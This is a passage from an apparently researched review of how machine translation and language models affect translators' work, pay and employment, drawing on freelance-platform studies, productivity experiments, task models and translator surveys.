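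If they did add one, the estimated fall in earnings depends on the currency unit. Suppose that every translator with a job earns $300 in a given month, and that the share of translators with a job falls by 6 percentage points. The method gives a 29 percent fall in earnings if they are measured in dollars and a 46 percent fall if they are measured in cents. The true fall in average earnings would be 30 percent if 20 percent of translators had a job to begin with, and 15 percent if 40 percent did. The safest reading of the 29.7 percent is that noticeably fewer translators found work in a given month. The figure for jobs has the same problem to a lesser degree, and probably understates the loss.

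Weekly totals for whole markets avoid most of this difficulty, because a total is rarely zero. The researchers could not download complete records for translation or web development, which have too many freelancers, but they downloaded them for eleven other markets. After ChatGPT's release, completed hires fell by 24 percent in business writing and 18 percent in language tutoring and interpreting, again compared with construction design. Completed hires rose in the other nine markets.

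The size of some gains casts doubt on the comparison group, construction designers. Photographers accepted 24 percent more jobs than the designers did, the largest gain of any market. A chatbot does little to speed up a photo shoot, so construction design was probably shrinking for unrelated reasons, which would make every other market look better than it was. In that case, web developers gained less than estimated and translators lost more.

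Qiao and colleagues also looked for markets that crossed the inflection point when OpenAI released GPT-4, a stronger model, on March 14, 2023. They think this happened in information security, financial planning, customer service and contract law. In all four, the first release raised the number of jobs and GPT-4 lowered it, but none of the decreases is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Across all 13 markets, the GPT-4 release had a significant effect on the number of jobs in only three, lowering it in writing and raising it in marketing and photography.

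The researchers also stress that no market went from losses to gains, a change their model rules out. But only three of the 13 markets started with losses, so only those three could have contradicted the model on this point. With just two full months of data between the releases, it is hard to separate the effect of GPT-4 from the slower spread of the original ChatGPT.

### Tasks that gain value when others go

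Both calculations treat a saved hour as one the employer no longer needs for that unit of work. Workers may instead spend it on the rest of the job. Gans recounts a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the remaining 10 percent. By the basic calculation, customers would have to buy ten times as much to keep everyone employed. Sales would not have to grow as much if workers put more time into the remaining tasks and the product improved.

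*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) models a job in which the qualities of the tasks multiply, so that one badly done task spoils the whole. The name comes from an earlier theory of production by the economist Michael Kremer, based on the same idea. In the model, the worker has a fixed amount of time, so when a machine takes over one task, the worker divides that time among the remaining tasks and does each of them better. Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism.

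Suppose that a loan adviser has nine hours for three tasks, that the quality of each task equals the hours spent on it, and that the result is the three qualities multiplied together. If the adviser spends three hours on each task, the result is 3 × 3 × 3 = 27. If a machine does the paperwork at quality 3, the adviser can spend 4.5 hours on each of the other two tasks, and the result is 4.5 × 4.5 × 3, or about 61. Even a machine that does the paperwork at half that quality raises the result to about 30.

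The adviser still works nine hours per loan, so s is zero even though a machine now does a third of the tasks. Pay for the remaining work may also rise, because the machine makes that work more valuable. Exposure scores, which add up tasks one at a time, will therefore overstate displacement in jobs like this. This conclusion is theoretical, and its relevance depends on whether customers want the better product. A borrower may value careful advice about a mortgage, but few people will pay more for a teller who spends longer on a routine deposit. The adviser's advantage also lasts only as long as the remaining tasks need a person.

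### Simple tasks and expert tasks

The effect on jobs and pay also depends on which tasks the machine takes. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks. Computers took over much of the routine work in both occupations, but the results were opposite.

| | Accounting clerks | Stock and inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of work that computers took over | Basic bookkeeping | Checking prices against official minimums |
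| Work that remained | Solving problems and making decisions | Counting, stocking and weighing goods |
| Workers, 1980 and 2018 | 1.62 million and 1.11 million | 0.54 million and 1.48 million |
| Hourly pay after inflation, 1980 and 2018 | $13.07 and $18.17 | $14.30 and $12.43 |

Workers must be able to do every task in their job that a machine does not do. Software removed the simpler part of accounting clerks' work and left the part that needs training, so fewer people qualified and those who did could earn more. It removed the harder part of inventory clerks' work, so many more people could do that job. *Beyond Job Displacement* (Autor and Thompson, 2026) reports that the number of inventory clerks rose by 175 percent while their pay fell by 13 percent.

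Two occupations could differ in many other ways, so the researchers tested the idea on 303 US occupations. They compared task descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared or been added. To measure expertise, they looked for words that are rare in everyday writing and typical of a particular field. Relative to other occupations, those that lost expert tasks tended to have lower pay and more workers by 2018, while those that lost simple tasks tended to have higher pay and fewer workers. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained tasks grew, and those that lost tasks shrank.

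Demand that responds weakly to price could also explain the fall in accounting clerk jobs. With an elasticity of 0.5, software that halved the hours per set of accounts would cut headcount by 29 percent if the saving were fully passed on to customers, close to the actual fall of 32 percent. Autor and Thompson rule this out in their model by assuming an elasticity above 1, but they concede that saturated demand is a plausible alternative. Saturated demand would not by itself explain why the remaining clerks' pay rose by 39 percent, so the pay rise is better evidence for their explanation than the job losses are.

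### Gains and losses within one occupation

Averages for an occupation can hide large differences between the people in it. In *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, Freund and Mann (2026) assume that each worker is better at some tasks than others. When a machine takes over a task, the time spent on it moves to the remaining tasks in proportion to their old shares. In their example, a job's four tasks take up 20, 40, 10 and 30 percent of the time, and after a machine takes over the first, the others take up 50, 12.5 and 37.5 percent.

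The change in a worker's pay then has two parts. One is common to the whole occupation and reflects displacement, productivity and prices. The other is personal:

Personal effect = (share of time on the automated task) × (average skill at the remaining tasks − skill at the automated task)

Skills are measured in logarithms here, so a difference of 0.1 means roughly 10 percent more output an hour. Suppose two clerks spend 20 percent of their time on a task that is then automated, and their remaining tasks expand to fill the week. Both have a skill of 0.5 at the remaining tasks, but the first has a skill of 1 at the automated task and the second has a skill of 0, so the first is better at the old job. After automation, the first clerk's pay falls by about 10 percent and the second's rises by about 10 percent, before any pay change common to the occupation.

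To estimate these skills, Freund and Mann grouped about 19,000 O*NET tasks into 38 clusters and had a language model estimate how much time each occupation spends on them. They combined this with the job choices and wages of Americans in a survey that began in 1979. They then assumed AI automates the tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as fully automatable. In this projection, moderate exposure raises wages on average and high exposure lowers them. Social skills become more valuable and analytical skills less valuable, and low earners gain slightly more than high earners.

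Many workers who lose out in highly exposed occupations stay in them, because the other jobs that suit them lose value too. Some workers from other occupations gain by moving in. In the 2025 version of the study, the largest gains went to people who moved into exposed office jobs they had avoided because they were poor at the tasks AI now does. That version assumed fixed prices for what each occupation produces, while the 2026 version lets those prices change.

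These projections cover only the pay of people who have work. The model has no unemployment, so it cannot show how many clerks an employer would dismiss. It also treats a person's skills as fixed, although a clerk might learn to handle customers better. Employers can also move tasks between jobs. In Gans's model of task bundling, pay depends on the most expert task in a job, so a bank that handed its tellers' disputed payments to a specialist team could lower the tellers' pay without automating that work.

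## The steps of a translation job and what machines do at each

Translation agencies split their work into separate tasks long before language models arrived, so it is fairly easy to see which of them machines have taken over. A commercial job usually goes through intake, terminology, drafting, correction, a second reading, layout and sign-off.

A translation memory is a database of sentences that people have already translated, and it shows the earlier translation when the same or a similar sentence appears again. Machine translation systems such as DeepL and Google Translate draft translations of sentences that nobody has translated before. Large language models can do this too, and they also follow instructions, such as a request for a shorter version. Translators use most of this software through a computer-assisted translation (CAT) tool, an editor that shows the original and the translation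 side by side.

### Intake and choice of workflow

Suppose a company that makes home blood-pressure monitors wants to sell them in Spain and sends a translation agency 41,300 words of English. A project manager might sort the job as follows.

| Text | Words | Route | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer reviews | 20,000 | Machine translation only | Newer reviews soon replace them |
| Help pages | 12,000 | Machine draft, then post-editing | Many readers, little danger |
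| Instructions for use | 6,000 | Medical translator, then a second reader | A mistake could harm a patient |
| App text | 1,500 | Translator with a language model | Must fit on a small screen |
| Warranty | 1,000 | Legal translator | The company is bound by the wording |
| Sales page | 800 | Translator | Has to persuade |

*Artificial intelligence, automation and the language industry*, by Moorkens and Guerberof Arenas, describes tiers of quality that resemble these routes. Organisations publish raw machine translation when a text has few readers and carries little risk, pay for post-editing (correcting a machine's draft) when the text matters more, and leave legislation, literary fiction and texts about medical devices to professionals. Some agencies send everything to post-editing because it is cheaper.

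In the example, nobody checks the Spanish translation of almost half the words. This displaces little paid work, since few companies would have paid a person to translate 20,000 words of reviews. Post-editing the help pages, however, probably reduces paid hours.

Quality estimation software can also predict how good each machine-translated sentence is, so that only doubtful ones go to a person. The head of ModelFront, which sells such software, said in Slator's *Does Word-Level Quality Estimation Really Improve AI Translation Post-Editing* that the sentences left for people are "never going to be super efficient". For example, if a post-editor needs half a minute for each of 70 easy sentences and three minutes for each of 30 hard ones, the job takes 125 minutes. If the software passes the easy ones without review, the job takes 90 minutes, but the editor's speed falls from 48 sentences an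 hour to 20.

The language pair also affects the choice. English to Spanish is among the easiest pairs for machines because they have so much text to learn from. For many smaller languages, language models still invent content or answer in the wrong language, according to Rachel Bawden's keynote abstract in the European Association for Machine Translation's *Proceedings of the 26th Annual Conference* (2026).

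Confidentiality can keep translators from using a tool that works well. *Locating Translation as a Craft in the Age of AI* (Chechelnitsky, Gururaja and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 19 professional translators in January and February 2026. One legal translator refuses to use language models at any point because of confidentiality, and two others are allowed to use only the CAT tools that their agencies provide. Translators can avoid sending a client's text to an outside company by running an open model on their own computer. The researchers recruited the translators through personal contacts and social media, so the interviews are better evidence of the range of practices than of how common each one is.

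### Preparation and terminology

Before translating, seven of the 19 read the whole text to learn its technical terms and tone. The agency may also supply a glossary, which might require *brazalete* for the monitor's cuff and forbid the equally correct *manguito*. The instructions to paid post-editors in *LangMark* (2025), a dataset of corrected machine translations, also include style guides and lists of words to leave untranslated.

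A translation memory is most useful at this stage, because it shows how the client's earlier documents handled a term. The legal translator often ignores suggestions for short phrases and looks for whole documents to reuse, because consistent wording matters so much in law. Language models help more with unfamiliar words. The interviewees who had tried them for translation mostly used them to search. One, who works with Sanskrit and other older Indian languages, finds their definitions better than a dictionary's.

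A person still has to judge the answer. Two interviewees had seen language models invent terms or get them entirely wrong. A third asks ChatGPT and Claude the same question until their answers agree. That agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because models that learned from similar text can make the same mistake.

### Drafting with and without a model

In the most detailed experiment on drafting, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators through the freelance sites Fiverr and Freelancer, 100 each for Spanish, Hindi and Arabic. Each translated six short English passages, including academic, political and literary ones, for a total of 1,800 tasks. They did the first without help, to measure their skill. For the other five, Merali randomly assigned each person one of 13 language models or no AI. Three experienced translators graded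 the results out of 7, and participants earned a bonus for each grade of 6 or more.

Translating a passage took 601 seconds on average without AI and 414 seconds with it, 31 percent less. The average grade rose from 4.51 to 4.71, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.148). When Merali adjusted for language and passage, the gain was 0.24 points (standard error 0.10), which is significant at the 5 percent level. The safest conclusion is that quality did not fall and may have risen slightly.

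The estimate of how much time AI saves is less precise than the experiment's 1,500 tasks suggest, because only 108 of them were done without a model, equivalent to the work of about 22 translators. The 95 percent confidence interval for the time saved runs from about 14 to 48 percent.

Merali mainly studied how the gains change as models grow. Among people who had a model, each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train it cut the time by a further 12.3 percent. Each such increase also raised grades by 0.18 standard deviations (about a quarter of a point) and earnings per minute by 16.1 percent.

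Merali reports that translators who had been slow on the unaided passage gained about four times as much from better models as fast ones, 21.1 percent against 4.9 percent. Both percentages appear to be relative to the average time for all translators, though the slow group took far longer.

| Group | Average time with AI | Time saved per tenfold increase in computing | Saving as a share of the group's own time |
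|---|---|---|---|
| Faster half | About 235 seconds | 21 seconds | 9 percent |
| Slower half | About 600 seconds | 90 seconds | 15 percent |

Slower translators still saved a larger share of their own time, but less than twice the share that faster translators saved. The saving for the faster half was also too small to distinguish from zero. Merali divided people by speed, so the result gives little evidence about those whose translations were poor.

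Newer models have long since overtaken Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the largest model in the experiment. In *CHORUS*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 30 licensed English–Chinese translators work with both the GPT-5.3 chatbot and a tool the researchers had built. The tool's seven AI agents each make suggestions about one aspect of quality, such as accuracy, terminology or style, and the translator accepts or rejects each suggestion separately. The translators finished 33.8 percent faster with the tool than with the chatbot. Automatic quality scores were also higher, though they are a weaker test than Merali's human grading.

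The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot be used to update Merali's 31 percent figure, but it suggests that checking a chatbot's work takes up much of a translator's time. The team interviewed six professionals beforehand, and all of them used chatbots as their main everyday AI aid. One complained that chatbots often redo a whole passage without showing whether they have corrected a term or only changed the style, so the translator has to check it all again.

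A second study with the same main title, *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), tested more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers. Each year of progress in models cut the time per task by about 8 percent. Larger models did better work on their own, but people did not produce better work with larger models than with smaller ones. Merali suggests that people stop once the result seems good enough. In the translation experiment, larger models led to higher grades, so it is unclear whether translators' work will also stop improving as models grow.

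Both translation trials timed only drafting and correction. If translating the monitor's instructions takes 30 hours from intake to sign-off, and those two steps take 16 of them, a 31 percent saving on the two steps is about five hours, or 17 percent of the job. The headcount formula from the previous section should use the 17 percent figure.

### How correction goes wrong

Post-editors compare each machine-drafted sentence with the original, keep what is usable and repair the rest. Whether this saves time depends on how much of the draft is usable. If translating a sentence from scratch takes T seconds, checking a draft takes r seconds, and a share p of the drafts need a complete rewrite, then:

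Average post-editing time per sentence = r + p × T

If translating from scratch takes 120 seconds (T) and checking a draft takes 40 (r), post-editing is faster as long as fewer than two thirds of the drafts need rewriting. If unreliable drafts raise the checking time to 80 seconds, the limit falls to one third. Weak models therefore add time to both checking and rewriting. In Merali's experiment, a model trained with a hundredth of the computing power would have saved about 103 seconds less than the average model, which saved 187.

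Weak drafts can also lower the quality of the finished text. In *Machine Translation and Post-Editing* (2026), translators and specialists in natural language processing corrected scientific text translated by three systems. The translators' corrected versions tended to be worse when the system's draft was worse. The specialists' versions scored higher on average and did not seem to be affected by poor drafts, perhaps because the specialists knew the subject. DeepL produced the best drafts, but the corrected versions of Systran's drafts scored higher than those of DeepL's, at 89.7 against 84.5.

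Modern systems make errors that are hard to notice because the surrounding sentences read well, and often the wrong ones do too. The instructions for the monitor might run to 400 sentences. If the machine gets one in a hundred dangerously wrong, the post-editor has to find four bad sentences among 396 sound ones, and one of the four may only be missing a "not". Trainee translators tend to accept fluent sentences whose meaning has shifted slightly, and they also rewrite sentences that were already acceptable.

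To help post-editors find errors, software can highlight words that may be wrong. *QE4PE* (2025) tested highlights made by people and by machines with 42 professional post-editors. How well the highlights worked depended on the subject, the language and the editor's speed, and human and machine highlights differed only modestly. More accurate highlighting alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

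A machine draft also limits the choices a translator considers, an effect known as anchoring. Moorkens and Guerberof Arenas think even high-quality post-edited text is likely to stay close to the machine's wording, because agencies tell editors to keep as much of it as possible. In a keynote abstract for the European Association for Machine Translation, machine translation researcher Antonio Toral argues that the translator should write first and AI agents should then help with revision, especially for creative texts and smaller languages. This would protect the translator's own ideas but give up much of the time saved on drafting.

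Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, adds that freelancers who only correct drafts lose the practice that taught them to translate, and that clients pay less for this work even though catching errors in fluent text takes skill. The long-term loss of skill is a prediction, since this is a position paper. Some translators share the concern. The legal translator interviewed by Chechelnitsky and colleagues would not recommend language models to beginners, who do not yet know what to look for.

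### Second reading, layout and sign-off

For important texts, a second linguist compares the finished translation with the original. ISO 17100, the international standard for translation services, requires this step. Software can check numbers, spelling and glossary terms, and a language model can list possible errors, but the linguist decides which of them matter.

A second reading is more useful when the reader does not tend to miss the same errors as the translator. If each misses a fifth of the errors independently, about one error in 25 survives. If both overlook errors in the same fluent sentences, as many as one in five may survive. An in-house translator told Chechelnitsky and colleagues that agencies had begun to deliver recognisably AI-generated text. The client's own reader may be the first person to examine such text closely.

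Layout was once partly the translator's job and now involves a good deal of automation. Spanish text usually takes more space than English, so a button in the monitor's app may need a shorter label. One translator who works on software asks a language model to shorten the text. Subtitles have to fit the time available, and streaming platforms often give translators a template with the timings already locked. Someone still has to check the finished screen or page, because a correct sentence can be cut off.

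At sign-off, a person or a company takes responsibility for the translation. Courts and immigration offices often require a translator's signed certification. Even without one, the translator answers to the client for errors that a machine introduced. The legal translator compared using AI for a draft to boiling something on the stove: "You can't turn your back to it." This responsibility limits how much checking time translators can save on risky texts, even when the drafts are usually right.

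### Legal, medical, literary and product text

Legal and medical translators put consistency and literal accuracy first. A warranty must use the same word for an obligation throughout, even if it sounds stiff. Translation memories suit this work because they reproduce approved wording. A new machine draft may vary a term for no reason, and an error can have legal or medical consequences.

Post-editing is often enough for product manuals, but a faithful translation of an advertisement may not persuade anyone. A translator of app text said that a brand that uses wordplay in English might use friendly sentence endings or emojis in Korean. Companies also ban words that do not fit their brand, and a CAT tool can enforce the list. Language models are useful here because they can produce many versions quickly, although the same translator finds that ChatGPT adds unnecessary words.

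People read literature partly for the author's style. A translator of Dickens has to decide how to render a Cockney accent that marks a character's class for English readers. There is no correct answer for a machine to find, and translators may reasonably disagree. One interviewee, who translates literary and religious texts, called ChatGPT's output bland and at best below average.

Evidence on whether AI saves literary translators time is mixed. *The impact of postediting on AI generative translation in Yemeni context* (2026), a study with 30 professional translators, found that ChatGPT made the work faster and cheaper, but that human editing was still necessary for tone and emotional nuance. Other literary translators have found that post-editing a machine translation takes more effort than translating from scratch. The difference may depend on how much of the style an editor tries to restore.

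### Interpreting

Exposure scores usually treat translators and interpreters as one occupation, but interpreters work with speech and have no time for most of the steps above. In simultaneous interpreting, they listen and speak at once, and nobody corrects the result before the audience hears it. Many machine systems turn the speech into text and then translate it, so a transcription error can end up in the translation.

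*Machine interpreting competitiveness* (Ding, 2026) compared five commercial systems from February 2026 with 14 professional interpreters and 12 advanced students, all working from English into Chinese. They interpreted a prepared speech by Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, and an unscripted interview with Dario Amodei of Anthropic. On the speech, the best system conveyed the meaning about as well as the stronger humans, but on the interview none of the systems came close to them. The machines sometimes produced nonsense and copied the speaker's hesitations, while the interpreters left out minor details to preserve the argument.

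Each kind of speech had only one speaker, so other differences, such as speaking speed, may explain part of the gap. The interview ran at about 170 words a minute and the speech at about 140. Ding also scored the final text on the screen, which the systems could revise as they went, and did not count delay. That probably favoured the machines, since an interpreter cannot take back a sentence the audience has already heard.

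## Work and pay for translators since machine translation

Translators have competed with free machine translation for longer than most office workers have had any AI tool. Google launched Google Translate in 2006, released it as a mobile app in 2010 and moved it to neural networks in 2016 and 2017. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Economists have used several of these dates to compare translators' work before and after a new tool arrived.

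### Jobs that employers never created

Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025), in *Lost in translation*, found that the number of translators and interpreters grew less in the parts of the United States where interest in Google Translate rose more. Their full study covers 695 local labour markets after 2010. Nobody records how much machine translation a city uses, so the economists measured local interest in Google Translate from Google searches.

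Coconote's *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), notes on a lecture about the research, reports that each 1 percent increase in the use of machine translation lowered translators' employment growth by 0.7 percentage points. In an essay on the study, Frey estimates that about 28,000 more translator jobs would have emerged between 2010 and 2023 without widespread use of machine translation.

These 28,000 jobs are positions that employers never created, not dismissals. Suppose a city has 100 translators and would normally add ten over some period. If the use of Google Translate rises by 4 percent more there than elsewhere, the estimate implies growth of 7.2 percent, so the city adds seven translators instead of ten and nobody loses a job. National figures fit this pattern. According to the 2026 Financial Times newsletter *How AI has de-skilled translation*, the number of US interpreters and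 translators rose steeply until about 2010 and then grew very slowly. Their pay relative to the average worker's peaked at about the same time.

Searches and jobs could move together for other reasons, so the economists added two checks. The first used an instrumental variable, which changes how much people use a tool but affects the outcome only through that use. Researchers then rely only on the variation in use that the instrument explains. The second used placebo regressions, which repeat the analysis where the tool should have no effect, so finding one would be a warning sign. The negative relationship held up under both checks, though nobody can fully prove that an instrument has no other effect on the outcome.

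The possibility that work moved elsewhere is harder to rule out. Translators can work from anywhere, so an agency in one city may start sending its texts to freelancers in another city or abroad. A comparison between cities would count this as lost work even if a person still does it. The national total of 28,000 also depends on a guess about what would have happened in a country without Google Translate, which can't be observed in any city. The direction of the effect is therefore more certain than the total.

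wxrks, a vendor of translation technology, objects to the measure itself. People who search for Google Translate mostly want to read a web page, while the companies that buy most translation use vendors and long-term contracts. This is a fair point about what searches capture. But random error in a measure usually makes an effect look smaller, so the objection would explain the result only if search interest also tracked something else that slowed hiring.

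The study also found that job advertisements in other occupations asking for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese grew more slowly in areas with heavy use of machine translation, though the slowdown was milder in IT and engineering. Counts of translators leave out this kind of loss, for example when a company no longer needs a German speaker in its sales team.

### Freelance work after neural translation and ChatGPT

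Google switched language pairs to neural translation on different dates. *AI-Driven Labor Substitution* by Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal, later published as *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution*, uses these differences to compare language pairs on a large freelance platform before and after the change. It separates regular translation from transcreation, which adapts a text such as a slogan to another culture. Regular translations fell by 13 to 20 percent, according to the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, while transcreation did not measurably change. Translators earned less, but prices did not clearly change, so the loss came mainly from fewer jobs.

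The same researchers then studied the effect of ChatGPT, using transactions from 2022 and 2023. This time both kinds of work fell, and by considerably more. Moving into creative work after 2016 would have served a translator well for six years, but it gave little protection on this platform once language models arrived.

Two other studies of freelance work after ChatGPT often come up in discussions of translators, but they are about writers. Hui, Reshef and Zhou found that freelancers in writing-related services on Upwork had 2 percent fewer jobs a month and 5 percent lower earnings. In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu found that postings for writing and coding work fell 21 percent relative to those for manual-intensive work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. The Decoder reports that the study covered 1.4 million postings and that those for writing fell by 30 percent.

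In *Winners and losers of generative AI*, Teutloff, Einsiedler and colleagues (2025) grouped about three million freelance job postings from January 2021 to September 2023 by the skills clients wanted, and compared each group with its earlier trend. According to CSH's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?*, translation postings fell by 30 percent for Western languages and by about 20 percent for others. The difference probably arises because machines translate the large Western languages better.

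| Study | What the researchers counted | Change |
|---|---|---|
| *AI-Driven Human Task Substitution* | Regular translations sold after Google's neural switch | −13 to −20% |
| Qiao and colleagues | Translation jobs accepted by each translator after ChatGPT | −9% |
| Teutloff and colleagues | Translation postings after ChatGPT, against trend | −30% for Western languages, about −20% for others |
| Financial Times | New translation projects on major online marketplaces, two years after ChatGPT | Almost −50% |

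These figures differ partly because some count clients' postings and others count the jobs translators accept. If postings fall by 30 percent and a fifth of translators leave the platform, each remaining translator has on average only 12.5 percent fewer jobs. Something like this seems to have happened after ChatGPT's release. Liu and colleagues, whose study is covered in the review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, found that jobs and active freelancers in writing and translation both declined, but jobs declined faster.

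The fall of almost 50 percent comes from the Online Labour Index, which the Oxford Internet Institute developed to track activity on freelance sites. That estimate covers a longer period than the others but has no comparison group, so it includes the effect of anything else that reduced online hiring. All these studies cover platforms where most contracts are short, and Teutloff and colleagues found the largest falls among short jobs. Staff translators and freelancers with regular clients may have fared differently.

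### Employment and wages up to 2026

The number of translators in the United States had been growing slowly, but the Financial Times reports that it has fallen markedly in the past five years and that translators' share of all employment is almost 20 percent below its peak. The number itself has fallen somewhat less, because total employment has grown. If total employment had grown by 5 percent since the peak, for example, a 20 percent smaller share would mean 16 percent fewer translators. Translators' typical pay is now consistently below the average for the whole economy for the first time.

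The data cover only employees. Freelancers have probably lost more work, because they have no long-term contracts to slow the loss. The relative pay of American translators has fallen, as Autor and Thompson found in other occupations that lost expert tasks. But the number of translators has not grown as employment in those occupations did, perhaps because clients can now do without a translator.

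In China, by contrast, official figures show that about 6.87 million people work in translation and that the number is growing by 0.9 percent a year, although the industry's output shrank in 2025. Fan (2026), in *AI抢走翻译员“饭碗”？* ("Is AI taking translators' livelihoods?"), reports these figures from Peng Tianyang, dean of a graduate translation school in Beijing, who took them from the industry's 2026 report. Output per translator therefore fell, as one would expect if people stayed in the occupation but earned less. Peng warns against too much pessimism because the output figure leaves out technology companies that sell AI translation. Their sales would raise the industry's total but would not necessarily go to translators.

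### What translators report, and who answers the surveys

Official counts miss much of what freelancers experience, so surveys fill some of the gap. For *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, Bowker and Rodrigues (2026) invited all of the roughly 2,750 members of Quebec's professional translators' association to answer a questionnaire in November 2025. It took about 45 minutes, and 499 people started it and 175 finished. Most respondents said their work was shifting from translating to post-editing, and many had lost work to AI. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4 percent were considering it and another 17.8 percent were undecided.

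The 29.4 percent is 58 respondents, from a membership of 2,750. Translators who are worried about AI have more reason to spend 45 minutes on a questionnaire about it, which would make the share too high. But people who have already left the profession are unlikely to be members, which would make it too low. Only four respondents had been translating for two years or less, and nearly half had been for more than 20. More than half were independent, and most worked from English into French, a pair that machines handle relatively well. Some people may also have started the questionnaire twice.

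Bowker and Rodrigues compare their results with surveys elsewhere:

| Survey | Who answered | Results |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, 2025 | Mostly independent translators, about 80 percent with ten or more years' experience | 66 percent expect to stay for at least five years; post-editing averages 23.5 percent of their work |
| France, 2022 | Translators who responded to the national translators' society | 57 percent refuse post-editing; 38 percent are dissatisfied, mainly with low rates and too little work |
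| European Language Industry Survey, 2026 | About half independent translators; the average age is high | Less work available overall, but more business in entertainment, arts and culture |

The European Commission's *European Language Industry Survey (ELIS) 2026 Results* (2026) lists several language industry associations among the survey's partners, such as the EUATC, Elia and GALA. People connected to these organisations are more likely to hear about the survey than someone who translates a few evenings a week, so the European figures describe established professionals better than the many part-timers who compete with them.

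In Quebec, 52.8 percent of surveyed translators are not thinking of leaving the profession, and in Britain 66 percent expect to stay, but the surveys asked different questions in different years, so these figures are hard to compare. The findings on lost work are more consistent. Ara's *Now I do believe that machines can affect my profession* cites surveys in which more than a third of translators had lost commissions or income because of AI. Established professionals dominate these samples, so inexperience is unlikely to explain most of the losses.

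### Lower rates before fewer translators

Much of the loss to translators comes from lower rates. An agency that used to pay for a translation from scratch now offers the same translator a lower rate to post-edit machine output. The translator still counts as employed but earns less per page.

Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles from English into Czech, told the Financial Times that one large agency used to offer $5 per minute of video but offered $1.50 when it moved to post-editing. A translator of legal, financial and academic texts between Spanish, English and Estonian said that agencies had cut their rates per word by about half.

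Whether a translator earns less per hour depends on how much time the machine draft saves. If the rate falls by a share k and the time per page falls by a share s:

Hourly pay after ÷ hourly pay before = (1 − k) / (1 − s)

Translators keep the same hourly pay only if the percentage of time they save is as large as the percentage cut in their rate. With the 31 percent time saving in Merali's experiment, a 50 percent rate cut lowers hourly pay by 28 percent, and the subtitle translator's cut from $5 to $1.50 lowers it by 57 percent. To earn as much per hour as before, that translator would have to work more than three times as fast.

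Careful post-editing may save less time than the experiment suggests. Mark Rawson, who translates between English and Chinese in Taiwan, told the Financial Times that post-editing was "two or three times harder than pure translation work" at half the pay, because he has to study the original and the machine's version together. Other translators said they had to rush to protect their hourly pay and worried about missing errors. An agency could therefore pay less per page and also get a worse translation.

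Post-editing is still a minority of most translators' work, which has limited the loss of income so far. If it takes up 23.5 percent of a translator's hours, the British average share of work, and pays 28 percent less per hour, total income would fall by about 7 percent. For the almost one-fifth of British respondents who said that post-editing made up more than half of their work, the fall would be at least 14 percent. Any loss of work would add to this. In the British survey, people who did more post-editing also considered their pay less fair.

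In China, post-editing has spread further. Companies there use it for about 40 percent of translation tasks and deliver nearly 30 percent with no human translator, according to the figures Peng cited. Huxiu's *年轻译员的窄路* (2026) ("The narrow road of young translators"), based on interviews with four translators, describes how agencies began cutting their rates in 2024, by 5 to 15 yuan per thousand characters each time, and stopped paying for repeated words. Offers of 30 to 40 yuan per thousand characters are now common for simple texts. Written translation in general pays 150 to 200 yuan or less, down from 350 to 500 yuan. However, the higher range was the price of high-end work in 2017, so the comparison probably exaggerates the fall for ordinary texts.

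Employment can fall later, as translators stop accepting the new rates. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing and that less skilled people are taking their place. Some agencies have also begun to deliver machine translations without post-editing. An employment count would show little of the shift to less skilled workers but all of the jobs lost when agencies drop post-editing, at least for staff translators.

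*Sociotechnical Effects of Machine Translation* (2025) attributes translators' problems less to machine translation itself than to how companies use it, with agencies imposing poorly paid post-editing through restrictive online platforms. These working arrangements affect pay, because a translator with several direct clients can refuse a low rate more easily than one who relies on a single platform. They have less effect on the number of translators, since an agency that can sell unedited machine translation does not need a translator for that work.

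### Growing volume, high earners and protected work

Frey reports that the revenue of the US translation industry grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, a rise of about 10 percent. US consumer prices rose by about 18 percent over the same period, so revenue fell by roughly 6 percent after inflation. The growth before inflation is some evidence for the productivity effect that optimists point to, in which cheaper translation lets companies translate far more text. The number of translated words may well have grown much faster than revenue, because the price per word was falling, but translators are paid out of revenue. These figures predate ChatGPT.

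Based on the Chinese figures, the volume of text would have to grow by roughly 74 percent to keep all translators busy. This estimate assumes that people once handled every task from scratch, that 30 percent of tasks now need no translator, that 40 percent need post-editing, which takes 31 percent less time, and that the remaining 30 percent take as long as before. The same number of tasks would then take 57.6 percent of the old hours.

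But companies would never have paid people to translate some of the texts that machines now handle alone. If that is true of all these texts, the other tasks need 82 percent of their old hours, and their volume would have to grow by only 22 percent to keep total hours the same. The real figure is probably somewhere in between. Any growth so far has not stopped the decline in translators' employment in the United States or in translation postings on freelance platforms.

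Averages can also hide people who are doing well. Anna, who runs a small translation company in China, charged 3,500 yuan for a day of interpreting in 2017 and can now charge direct clients up to 8,000 yuan for high-end work. Her company specialises in medicine and earns 600,000 to 700,000 yuan a year, still less than the 700,000 to 800,000 it earned before the pandemic halved its income. Another of the four translators in the Huxiu article earns 110,000 to 160,000 yuan a year from written translation, alongside a job in pharmaceuticals, and refuses written work that pays less than 250 yuan per thousand characters.

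Higher pay for the remaining jobs can also be misleading. Demirci and colleagues found that the postings left on their platform after ChatGPT were more complex and better paid. If a market has five simple jobs at $50 and five difficult ones at $200, and four of the simple jobs disappear, the average rises from $125 to $175 although no client pays more than before. In the US wage data, translators' pay has fallen relative to everyone else's, so high earners have not made up for losses elsewhere.

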